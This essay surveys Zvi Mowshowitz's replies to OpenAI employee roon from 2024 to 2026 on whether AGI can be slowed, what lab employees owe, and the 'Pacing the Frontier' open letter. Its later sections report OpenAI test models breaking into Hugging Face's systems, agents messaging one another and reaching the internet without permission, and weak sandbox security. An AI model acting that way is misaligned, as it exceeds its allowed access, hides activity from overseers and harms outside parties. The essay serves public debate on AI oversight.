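# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to roon on AGI, 2024 to 2026

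## Who the two writers are, and why Mowshowitz calls roon candid

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, deals mainly with artificial intelligence. The pseudonym roon belongs to a technical employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, who posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @tszzl. Between 2024 and 2026, Mowshowitz quoted and answered roon's posts in the newsletter. Much of their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They have disagreed about whether anybody can stop or slow its development, what people who work at an AI lab are responsible for, and how serious the danger is. The dates of their exchanges matter because by July 2026 roon had signed an open letter in which lab employees asked for the means to slow AI development.

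Mowshowitz describes his newsletter on its introductory page as primarily a blog about AI, usually with five posts a week. One of these is a long, numbered weekly roundup that starts with the uses of language models and moves toward catastrophic risk. He now considers himself a journalist, though he follows rules friendlier to sources than most journalists do. The notes to *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and his eleventh appearance on the show, describe his output as the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. In that episode, he said that a large chance of disaster remains even if people do nearly everything right, unless countries cooperate to a degree with little precedent. But in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post from the same month, he wrote that he did not yet favor a full pause and that this could change quickly.

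roon probably gave his fullest account of himself in a late-2024 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. The interview reached a wider audience as The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*. Shapira credited him with coining "shape rotator" and "wordcel" in 2021, tech-industry slang for people with spatial and mathematical gifts and people with verbal gifts, respectively. roon said he wanted to document the rise of the AI industry in San Francisco and supply a narrative voice that he felt the period lacked. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, put roon's following in the hundreds of thousands in 2024. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in July 2026 that this popularity had made roon, an OpenAI researcher, an "extremely-unofficial company representative". The phrase comes from the blog's *Highlights From The Discourse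 On The Hugging Face Incident*, a collection of reactions to the news that an OpenAI model had broken into another company's computers during a test.

### How the commentary works

A typical exchange appears in *AI #153*, Mowshowitz's roundup for late January 2026, in a passage on choosing between AI products. Mowshowitz reprints a post in which roon calls Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, "really amazing", but admits that a weekend of using it from his personal account instead of his work one gave him some empathy for users, because it was a bit slow. A user called Ohqay asks whether the work account is faster, and roon answers that it is super fast because OpenAI doesn't run its internal version at full load. Above the quotations, Mowshowitz writes, "Roon is a real one," and wonders how many people would pay double for a faster version.

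roon's first post only implied that OpenAI's staff get a faster product than its customers do, and he said it outright when Ohqay asked. Mowshowitz compliments roon, then moves straight on to a business idea that roon never raised. Unlike Ohqay, who addresses roon directly, Mowshowitz is writing about him for his own readers.

Some mentions of roon are even briefer. Elsewhere in *AI #153*, Mowshowitz credits him in half a sentence with an observation about how chatbots respond when asked to rate a text. Readers of such a mention learn that Mowshowitz thought the remark worth passing on, but very little about why roon holds the view or how he would answer an objection.

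*Read the Roon*, which Mowshowitz published on March 5, 2024, follows one argument from its beginning. He says he wrote it largely to preserve the discussion, which started when roon told people to stop worrying about AGI because it would arrive whatever they did. Mowshowitz quotes that statement, the angry answers from several critics, roon's defense, and then a long exchange with Leahy about duty. The exchange includes a reply by Leahy in seven numbered parts, which Mowshowitz advises many of his readers to skip. Mowshowitz comments between the quotations, so he can accept one sentence of roon's and reject the next.

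The length of *Read the Roon* also leaves room for people to change their positions. Christian Keil, another participant, objected that Leahy had explored why roon's outlook would be bad if it were wrong without showing that it was wrong, and Leahy conceded the point. When roon returned to the argument on March 7, two days after publication, Mowshowitz added the new reply to the post and answered it paragraph by paragraph. The post shows roon thinking the argument over for a week, which is much better evidence of what he believes than a roundup item that records a remark on the day he makes it.

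### The "Worthy Opponent"

At the start of *Read the Roon*, Mowshowitz calls roon one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on AI development, the risk that AI destroys humanity, and what to do about that risk. He credits roon with thinking, clearly valuing good things over bad things, taking up the actual questions instead of denying or hiding from them, and being unafraid to call idiots idiots. He also finds roon fun to read, though he describes roon's arguments as "some good, some bad and many absurd".

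The praise is guarded, since Mowshowitz treats roon as a candidate for the title but stops short of awarding it. It is also comparative. If only a few people qualify, then in Mowshowitz's view most of those who want to press ahead with AI are not engaging with the question at all, and roon gets some of his credit by comparison with them. Still, Mowshowitz's respect for roon affects how he argues. He calls one of roon's answers to Leahy "a very good response" and looks for the most sensible reading of its weaker parts. Near the end, he says he would like to think roon agrees that both of them belong to the group who can improve the odds.

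Leahy's thanks were more critical. He thanked roon for "having the balls to say it how it is", then said people now had to do something about it instead of giving up. A little later he said roon was performing a big public service by standing as a grim warning to others. Leahy thought roon's attitude was disastrous, and he valued a plain statement of it from inside the leading lab, which its opponents could use. Tolga Bilge, another critic, took the same remarks as a reason for governments to step in.

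Examples of Mowshowitz crediting roon's candor, as he did in 2024, are harder to find later on. The clearest is "Roon is a real one", from January 2026, but the stakes were low. roon had admitted that his employer's product was slow for ordinary customers, in a post that also called it amazing. In an exchange in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, from August 2026, Mowshowitz agrees with roon but offers no opinion on his honesty. roon had written that playing down the importance of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns human control or prediction, was false modesty. A stranger told him that he sounded like a religious fanatic. "I am a religious fanatic, thank you for noticing," roon replied. Mowshowitz comments that the situation does bode poorly, as roon had said, and that one should otherwise carry on as one would have anyway.

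### What candor covers

Candor here means saying in public what one believes when silence or a smoother answer would be easier. The word fairly summarizes Mowshowitz's opening paragraph, although he writes there of engaging with the questions. He plainly thinks roon is often wrong, even when candid. Candor is still useful to readers because it shows them what someone in roon's position thinks, so that people can argue with the real view.

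Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not signed the July 2026 letter when Alexander wrote about it, and Alexander could only guess why. He suggested that Altman might be trying to please both the safety-minded faction inside the company and the Trump administration. He was more direct about roon, writing that roon "seems spooked". Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, noted when introducing the 2024 interview that roon was careful not to speak for OpenAI. Labenz still found the conversation "quite telling" about how people there think, though he distrusted several of roon's conclusions.

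The line between roon's opinion and OpenAI's is less clear than that disclaimer suggests, partly because of what roon himself has written. In the 2024 argument he appealed to his position, though not to the company's authority, by telling readers that his view should be "all the more clarifying coming from someone at OpenAI". Bilge then restated the post as roon telling everyone that OpenAI had basically no control over the speed of development, which made one employee's opinion sound almost like an admission by the company. At other times roon has sounded nothing like a spokesman. Mowshowitz's *AI #134* records that in September 2025 roon declared his love for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, because it had apologized to customers for a fault that he thought most software companies would consider routine.

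roon works for OpenAI, which is a reason to consider whether each of his statements helps the company. His praise for Anthropic and his admission about Codex did OpenAI no commercial good, so they are decent evidence that he says what he thinks. His enthusiasm for Codex in the same post is weaker evidence, since an employee has reason to express it whether or not he believes it. His 2024 claim that AGI would happen anyway is difficult to judge. It gave OpenAI's critics an argument for regulation, but it also suited the company, because a lab has less to answer for if its product is coming regardless. roon may well have believed the claim, and Mowshowitz treats him as though he did, but the post alone isn't enough to tell.

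Roon writes under a pseudonym, but he still takes a risk by speaking. Everyone knows he works at OpenAI, and he told Shapira that people expose his identity about five times a year, so OpenAI could find him if he embarrassed it. His anonymity is therefore less of a reason to doubt him than it would normally be. It does prevent readers from checking how senior he is or which projects he sees up close. Mowshowitz sometimes labels him "roon (OpenAI)" in his 2026 posts, which identifies only his employer.

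roon's tone can also make his views hard to read, because he is a humorist as well as a commentator. In one of the posts collected in *Read the Roon*, he complains that people take his vague tweets to be about AGI when they are about love. After Leahy's long reply in 2024, roon posted that Leahy had "kinda cooked my ass", which readers could reasonably take as an admission of defeat. Months later, when Shapira congratulated him on conceding, roon said that he had been "partly being theatric" and that both sides had made great points. He added that he did not fully endorse everything he had written in that thread, and that his philosophy was still changing. This correction is itself candid, but it also means that a single post from roon, however frank it sounds, is a poor guide to his settled opinion.

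Mowshowitz records that during the 2024 argument, roon explained why he deletes some of his tweets. He said he does not do it to protect secrets, since he would never tweet a secret. He deletes tweets when "miscommunication risk is high", and he called people who take screenshots antisocial. So he gives his opinions freely but does not share confidential facts about OpenAI, which is what anyone should expect from an employee and is compatible with believing what he does say. His deletion of tweets that strangers are likely to misread is more awkward, because such a tweet is often also one that embarrasses its author, and roon alone decides which problem he is dealing with. Removing a misleading tweet helps readers, but it also spares him from having to defend it later. Mowshowitz did not comment on this explanation and replied instead to roon's point about anxiety, in a post whose declared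 purpose was to keep the discussion from disappearing.

### Limits of the record

In the passage that Mowshowitz reprints, Bilge mentions a reply from roon that was already gone when Bilge wrote. Only Bilge's agreement with it survives. Readers depend on whoever copied such posts before they disappeared.

Mowshowitz copies quotations carefully for someone who publishes five long posts a week. He says on his newsletter's introductory page that he sometimes condenses quotations, fixes typos and capitals, and moves paragraph breaks, usually without marking the changes. He tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also warns that he can't verify everything at the speed he works, and that corrections after publication are common.

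A reader of *Read the Roon* complained in the comments that Mowshowitz had changed roon's meaning by leaving out the word "half". In the post, roon said AGI would still happen if he, Altman and his colleagues dropped dead, but he had actually written "half my colleagues". The reader took the version without "half" to mean that some other company would build AGI, and the original to mean that OpenAI is close enough to finish the job with half its people gone. The post now includes the word, presumably because Mowshowitz put it back.

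Mowshowitz also chooses which of roon's posts to quote. The newsletter leaves out posts that he found dull or never saw, so a reader who knows roon only through Mowshowitz may think him more serious or more quarrelsome than he is on X. Nobody appears to have published a full count of the exchanges, so there is no sound basis for saying how often Mowshowitz quotes roon or sides with him.

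## Whether anyone can stop or slow AGI

In late February 2024, roon told his followers to stop worrying about when AGI would arrive. "Pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi imo," he wrote, and he advised people to be anxious about "stupid mortal things" instead, such as whether their parents hated them. Mowshowitz copied the posts into *Read the Roon*. Together they make an argument with four steps:

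1. AI developers are already on course for AGI and need no great change of direction to reach it.
2. If roon, half his colleagues and Sam Altman dropped dead, AGI would still happen.
3. If someone at OpenAI feels no control over this, everyone else should feel none either.
4. Worry about something outside one's control is idle, so people should stop worrying about AGI.

The claim about roon's colleagues could mean that a rival would take over or that OpenAI was close to building AGI. A rule that binds every competitor would deal with the first problem, but in the second case a government would have had to act quickly on OpenAI itself. The word "half" suggests the second reading, but roon didn't say which he meant.

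On either reading, roon imagined people vanishing while the company's computers, code and money remained. That is weak evidence of what would happen if the same people were alive and decided to stop. Altman could at least interrupt OpenAI's research by ordering a halt, even if his death might not stop it.

### What the critics answered

Simeon, a critic, replied that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the forefront of AI, and that OpenAI alone was more than a year ahead. He thought any one of those people could change the timing. He gave no source for either number. If he was right about the lead, though, OpenAI's withdrawal would only have delayed AGI by about a year, until a rival caught up.

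One of Mowshowitz's readers, who thought roon was basically right, expected that if OpenAI gave up its lead, somebody else, quite likely somebody worse, would win several months or even a few years later. The reader granted that the delay might make the difference between a good future and a bad one, but wouldn't bet on it. So a defender of roon and one of his angriest critics both thought that OpenAI's choices affected when AGI would arrive, but they disagreed about how much the extra time was worth.

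PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, said AGI requires hordes of highly paid engineers, an unrestricted supply of extremely complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies gamble. This is a good reply to roon's first step, because even if nobody needs to change course to reach AGI, many people must keep doing what they are doing. Governments can restrict some of what those people depend on, though it doesn't follow that they will.

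Tolga Bilge came closest to agreeing with roon. He thought OpenAI could pause, but that a less responsible company would take its place and investors would move their money there. He concluded that governments had to solve a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody wants to hold back alone.

Bilge's answer points to the weakest step in roon's argument. Suppose five labs can each build AGI. No single lab can prevent AGI by closing, because the other four would continue, but if all five close, none of them builds it. Likewise, the fact that no person can stop AGI alone doesn't show that people can't stop it together. roon's inference from his own position to everyone else's has another gap, because although most strangers have less influence over AGI than an OpenAI engineer does, a president or the head of a chip company has powers that no engineer has.

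roon could have repaired the argument by predicting that labs and governments would never agree to stop, even though they could. That is a forecast about politics, and it is much harder to refute. He may have said something like it in his deleted reply to Bilge, but the surviving posts don't make the case.

Mowshowitz partly agreed with roon. He wrote that anxiety about AGI is useless for most people, since they are not trying to gain control over AI and should not be. But roon had treated all such anxiety as idle because nobody had any control. Mowshowitz thought people needed to hear the opposite, and he saw the lack of control as a reason to gain some.

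### How far roon retreated

roon first answered that campaigners were harassing him over a post about worrying only about things within one's control. He added that people could watch "the dance of the gods" but shouldn't fret about the outcome, and that political culture mistakes general anxiety for civic duty. Scott Alexander replied with a joke: there is only one God, who finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals gum up the plans of false ones.

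roon conceded much more in his answer to Leahy. "You, Connor, are obviously not powerless," he wrote, and he told Leahy to do what he could for his cause. He said Leahy's students were not powerless either. He also denied belonging to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology developed as fast as possible. He now claimed only that most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, and that dwelling on it does them no good. His own rule was to do his duty without worrying about the result, and he said he had taken concerns to OpenAI's leaders.

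With this, roon stopped inferring from his own lack of control that no one had any. Mowshowitz welcomed the change, but thought roon himself could perhaps slow AGI meaningfully "if he put his mind to it", which roon had not granted.

Christian Keil then summarized the remaining difference by saying that roon believed the main forces shaping the world operate above the level of individual intention, while Leahy believed a clear-thinking person can deliberately alter the world. roon replied "Yes". Mowshowitz called both ideas obviously true. He concluded that people collectively have control over AI's path and can use regulation and the law if necessary. By then roon had conceded that some individuals have influence, but not that any group could slow AGI, and he had given no sign that he wanted any group to do so.

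### The "magic button"

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. roon soon wrote that if people could coordinate a global slowdown in AI capabilities that day, he "would likely press that magic button". Mowshowitz reprinted the post and roon's reason for it in *AI #179 Part 2*, a roundup from the end of that month. roon said the best researchers he knew in alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend, were progressing ten times as fast as two years earlier, so six months of their work with current AI would make for "a vastly safer world".

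On this view, the value of a pause depends on what researchers can do with the time. Alexander recalled that in 2023 some people had argued for saving a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, and he agreed with roon that AI had reached that point. But he warned that AI will always be better in a year, so the same argument will always favor waiting another year, until it is too late. He expected any agreement to take a long time, so he wanted work on one to begin at once. roon's tenfold figure is an unmeasured impression of people he knows, but even a much smaller gain would make six months more useful than in 2024.

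"Roon is correct," Mowshowitz wrote. He also said that he appreciated roon because "he will Say The Thing" even when he knows how people will react. A person can be willing to press a button that has no downsides and still oppose a real slowdown, which would be dangerous and expensive. Mowshowitz complained that many of roon's critics responded as if roon had proposed a real slowdown, when he had proposed only the button.

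Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, objected to the word "magic". As Alexander recounts the exchange, Irving pointed out that specific plans for a global slowdown already exist. Alexander agreed with him on this point, writing that skeptics used to say AI would need magic to get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and companies then got it by ordinary means. The objection is fair, because roon had come to want a slowdown but his wording still made it sound like something nobody could arrange.

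### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprinted it in full the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

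Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 names, including "Roon — Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI". roon said that he had signed under his real name and that the organizers thought the pseudonym was cooler. Signatories were a small share of staff, 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic by one early count Mowshowitz quoted, but they included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The total later reached nearly 1,400, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

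Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", rather than for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz stressed the same condition. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than that summer's. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, thought the "tools" would include a treaty that both the United States and China would want to sign, and technology that lets each check on the other. An inspector might need to confirm, for example, that nobody was training a model above an agreed size.

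Some signatories worried more about China than about rival American labs. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that coordination among the American labs could be straightforward, and that a geopolitical arms race was the much larger threat. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would achieve anything, because the U.S. government was unwilling to let international bodies make decisions about a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that public signals like the letter give officials political cover to act.

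Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and said he would have gone further. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but he judged that many of the signatories would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

The letter's argument is close to the one Bilge made to roon in 2024, that governments have to help because one company would lose too much by holding back alone. By signing the letter, roon endorsed preparations for a kind of control that he had once told readers nobody had. His signature alone doesn't show that he wanted an immediate slowdown. His magic-button post comes closer to showing that, but in it he wrote "likely" and assumed that somebody had already solved the coordination problem.

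### Whether one lab should stop first

Much of the remaining argument is about what kind of contest the labs are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model from game theory. Mowshowitz preferred the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. Irving denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma and thought the danger was great enough for one lab to stop without waiting for the rest. The difference is easiest to see with two labs, each of which can race or slow down.

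| Situation | How a lab ranks the outcomes, best first | What would persuade it to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | It races alone; both slow; both race; it slows alone | A penalty for racing |
| Stag hunt | Both slow; it races alone; both race; it slows alone | Confidence that the other lab will slow |
| Extreme danger | Both slow; it races alone; it slows alone; both race | Nothing more, since slowing is better whatever the other lab does |

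Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, didn't think it rational for anyone to be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab. He said this conclusion depends on how dangerous things are. He added that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to do the same. He thought industry agreements, federal laws and treaties would all be better, but that they might take years that the world may not have.

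In an interview written up by Tom Reed, Irving said that fewer than ten people could probably cause a slowdown if they agreed to it. He meant the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He complained that the lab heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things." If Irving is even roughly right about the number, roon's 2024 claim that nobody has control was badly wrong, although those people might still fail to agree.

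roon remained skeptical of a unilateral slowdown, and here Alexander sided with him. Alexander estimated that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Even that much would require the company to hold on to its researchers and computing power without using them. He thought it more likely that the researchers would move elsewhere and cloud providers would find other customers. Progress might even speed up, because the leading project would then have more of both. Meanwhile the most safety-conscious lab would have lost its influence, and its collapse would become a warning against listening to people worried about AI.

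Mowshowitz wanted a lab to say publicly that it would slow down if all its competitors did, and to lobby for such an agreement even at some financial cost. He also suggested that labs develop ways to verify compliance, and that they take seriously any promise to join forces with a rival instead of racing it.

Alexander's 10% is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it leaves out the effect Irving cares about most. Alexander assumes the other labs would carry on and absorb whatever the departing lab left behind, whereas Irving expects some of them to follow it. Who is right depends largely on why the others are racing. A lab that fears losing might slow down if the leader stopped, while one that wants to win would see a chance to get ahead. Altman said OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, but as Alexander noted, he didn't say whether this applied to one model or all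 of them, so we can learn little from the episode about how rivals respond.

A lab can also slow down without leaving the race, and Alexander's warning applies less to that. Mowshowitz argued in July that every lab was spending far too little on alignment and would serve its own interests by spending more, even if its capabilities advanced a bit more slowly. He also wanted labs to pause training of frontier models whenever they failed required safety tests. In August he considered several ways to pace the whole industry. He was most interested in requiring developers to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that their system is safe enough, though he admitted that this would be harder to implement than some alternatives.

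In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving about a lab stopping alone, but he was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago". He thought it plausible that the labs were entering a phase in which each would do better to pause even without an agreement, and that one lab pausing would make an agreement much easier. His position was closer to Irving's than roon's was, although he still opposed a full pause at the time.

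These summer statements are still the clearest guide to the three men's views in December 2026, but the debate inside OpenAI has developed since then. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had shared safety standards. He thus wanted labs to start slowing down before any treaty existed. This is closer to Irving's view than to roon's, though Pachocki hoped that many labs would slow down.

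On the day of Pachocki's appeal, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In October, Altman described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would face a "reality check" over how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

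## What people who work at an AI lab are responsible for

roon's claim that AGI would arrive without him sounds like an excuse, since few people hold a replaceable worker responsible for much. Simeon rejected the excuse and said the people at the forefront would have "blood on their hands" if haste led to disaster. But when the argument turned to his own conduct, roon did not plead that OpenAI could replace him. He told Leahy that he had found his duty long before the market rewarded him for it, and that he was fulfilling it.

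roon's rule, which he called several thousand years old, was to "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome." In his reply of March 7, 2024, which *Read the Roon* preserves, he also called this duty dharma. The Sanskrit word has many meanings, but here it roughly means the right conduct for a particular person in a particular place in life. roon said much more about how to carry out a duty than about how to choose one.

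Because nobody can calculate every future, roon thought people must commit to something and steel themselves against doubt. His examples were a founder who weighs the alternatives, then stops wondering every minute whether to do something else, and a married person who doesn't reconsider whenever an attractive stranger walks by. He wrote that action will fail if people constantly demand evidence for continuing it, and that this is why the greatest startups look like cults.

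Roon also thought that anxiety had lost much of its usefulness. It once led families to check that they had enough food for the winter, but now people feel it about promotions and dating, and it leaves them less able to act. He believed that most good outcomes come from extraordinary people who are free to do the work that comes naturally to them. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that work can come naturally to someone without being good work to do.

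### Leahy's objections

Leahy wrote most of his reply in the language of spirits and shamans, and invited readers to translate it. Translated, his objection was that roon was confusing peace of mind with a good world. He told a story, which he asked readers to treat as fiction, about AI researchers who came to believe that their own company would doom them. They drove into the desert and took LSD instead of quitting, protesting or petitioning the government. They came back too relaxed to confront their chief executive, though the danger had not changed.

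roon said he sympathized and did care how the world is. He answered that anxious people are less effective, which is often true but meets only part of the objection. A calm engineer may do better work than a frightened one, and whether that helps anybody depends on the work.

Leahy also said that roon's philosophy amounted to "I was just following orders." roon denied that he meant taking orders from someone else, but added that letting a trusted person define one's duty can be honorable if that person is braver and sees further. For an employee, this is a large exception, because it could cover almost anything a respected chief executive decides to build.

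Leahy's best objection was that a self-chosen duty can justify anything. He said that people who work on the most dangerous technologies tend to hold philosophies that amount to doing whatever they want, and that he had once been one of them. His objection means that calling the work a duty adds nothing to the case for doing it, though it doesn't prove that roon chose badly. roon needed a separate reason to think that building AGI at OpenAI was good, and in this exchange he offered little beyond his general optimism about the technology.

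Leahy conceded to Keil that he hadn't given a reason to think OpenAI's work was bad. He had attacked only how roon reasons, and said he had made the case about AI itself many times elsewhere. Someone who expects OpenAI's work to turn out well could therefore accept all of Leahy's criticism and still want roon to stay. Leahy was vague about what roon should do instead. He wanted people to care, become powerful and act, but said he had no simple action to recommend. He granted that for 99% of people, handing their judgment to something larger is usually the better choice, but he expected more of roon because of roon's talent and large audience.

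### Arjuna and Oppenheimer

roon supported his ethic with two examples, one from scripture and one from history. Arjuna is the warrior hero of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture set on a battlefield. He sees relatives and teachers in the army of the Kauravas, his cousins, and lays down his bow. Krishna, the god who drives his chariot, persuades him to fight. roon said that Arjuna must fight because it is the right thing to do.

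Mowshowitz said he had never read the Gita. Judging from a short passage, he counted four arguments for the killing: Krishna commands it, the soul cannot die, the other side started the war, and the war has to end. He found the combination highly suspicious.

He missed the argument closest to roon's, which is in the same chapter. Krishna tells Arjuna that he has a right to his actions but not to their results, which is almost certainly the source of roon's rule. But the Gita suits roon less well than he supposed. Arjuna was born into the warrior class whose duties Krishna appeals to, whereas roon found his own duty. Arjuna also stops to question the war when the armies are already facing each other. Near the end, Krishna tells him to reflect on everything he has heard and then do as he chooses.

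J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs. roon argued that Oppenheimer had to build the bomb despite the risks of igniting the atmosphere and destabilizing the world, and that if he had been indecisive, he would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans". Mowshowitz replied that, as he understood it, the Germans never got very close to building a bomb and American leaders saw Russia as the true enemy throughout.

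Mowshowitz is right about the Germans. Their army gave up control of the nuclear project in 1942 because it had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. He is only partly right about Russia. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start, but many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. They could not have known in 1943 how little Germany had done, so roon can fairly call Oppenheimer's commitment reasonable at the time he made it.

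By the end of 1944, however, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project. Oppenheimer and nearly everyone else stayed, and Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The scientists had also calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, rather than relying on faith that it wouldn't. So Oppenheimer is a good example of commitment under uncertainty, but his project also continued after the reason many people had for joining it was gone.

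AI researchers now have a reason for their work similar to Rotblat's fear of a German bomb. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anyone who works at a lab for Pachocki's reason should keep checking, as Rotblat did, that it still holds.

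### When to reopen a commitment

In *Read the Roon*, Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can do great work while constantly arguing about whether to do it. He thought people should have that debate once, then reopen it only when circumstances change and they get "sufficiently powerful new information". How readily they should reopen it depends on the commitment. He put marriage near one extreme, where people should keep the commitment almost no matter what. He put both building AGI and trying to stop it at the other extreme, where people should be most willing to reconsider, so this applies to Leahy as well as roon.

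Mowshowitz gave two reasons for treating some kinds of work differently. Some can more obviously do both good and harm, and some involve learning more along the way. Both reasons apply to AGI, which could do enormous harm or good, and whose builders discover much of what it can do only by building it. He wrote that these builders may need something like faith to get through the day, but they must be able to give it up when it stops making sense.

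He also suggested that people ask themselves whether their work on a particular project makes a good outcome more likely. The work might, for instance, improve people's ability to understand and control AI faster than it makes AI more capable. This question is more useful than asking whether the project is their duty, because an honest person could find that their work doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

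Under Mowshowitz's rule, the committed person decides which information is powerful enough, so someone acting on faith from day to day can always find a reason why the latest news doesn't qualify. One remedy, which AI companies have tried, is to decide in advance what would count. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their promises to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place.

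Sanders thought that moment had arrived, and he asked all three to pause. Mowshowitz, who reprinted Sanders's letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, noted that OpenAI had invoked the critical threshold days earlier for a model called Astra. OpenAI had locked the model down and taken extra precautions, which Mowshowitz approved of, but it was not interested in an extended pause.

### roon's reports to leadership

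roon's best answer to the charge of following orders was that he had spoken up. He told Leahy that when a deployment worried him, he had gone to OpenAI's leaders to try to exert influence. "In each case I was wrong to worry," he added. He also said that during the company's crisis, when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, he had reminded people that alignment research was vital.

Mowshowitz charitably presumed roon meant that each situation had worked out, and was confident that roon had been right to raise his concerns anyway. He thought most employees' concerns should turn out to be unfounded, because people who wait until they are certain will speak up too late. He found it scary that anyone had needed a reminder about alignment. Leahy, less charitably, thought roon was easy to reassure because the culture around him had developed ways to do it, even if his managers were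 perfectly nice people.

roon's account is too thin to settle this. He didn't say how many times he had complained, about which products, or how he knew afterward that he had been wrong. It is decent evidence that in early 2024 a technical employee could take a worry to the top and keep his job. It can't show that OpenAI's leaders would have changed course for a justified worry, because by his own account he never brought them one.

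Good outcomes don't prove that the risks were small, either. If each of ten releases had a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm, all ten would still go well about 60% of the time. roon was also talking about deployment, meaning the release of AI to users, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident.

Other employees fared worse when they raised concerns. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz discussed OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which was partly over his discussions with outside colleagues. Aschenbrenner claimed that such discussions were normal at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz wrote that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. Mowshowitz thought the accusation had no merit if that was true, and that it was far worse if OpenAI really did fire people for discussing non-confidential facts about safety.

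In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. roon's account could also be true, since raising a concern privately with Altman is different from raising it with outsiders. But an employee who was unhappy with Altman's answer may have had nowhere else to raise the concern.

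### New information in 2026

According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, a team noticed AI agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission in late May. A month later, on-call staff saw more of the same and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing in July, the leaders responsible didn't know about the messages. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Mowshowitz called this "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture".

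In 2024, roon described a worried employee going to the leadership, but these employees apparently weren't worried enough to do that. Mowshowitz guessed that they had looked at how little harm the agents had done so far and missed the sign that something had gone fundamentally wrong. OpenAI promised to define which warning signs staff must report and who decides how to respond.

Executives may share some of the blame. A researcher who posts as StellaAthena claimed to have personally warned OpenAI and Anthropic that their security for testing AI agents was inadequate, and said several former employees had done the same. StellaAthena blamed company culture and a lack of support from executives, based partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check.

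roon was more forgiving. He wrote that the safety researchers at both labs were the most "neurotic paranoid talented" people on the planet, and that these things still happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, said he would at least have used an AI to check the sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests a model. roon replied that Yudkowsky would have had to leave the job to "very smart mortals" and outside vendors, and that sometimes something would go wrong. He conceded that this was consistent with Yudkowsky's broader point.

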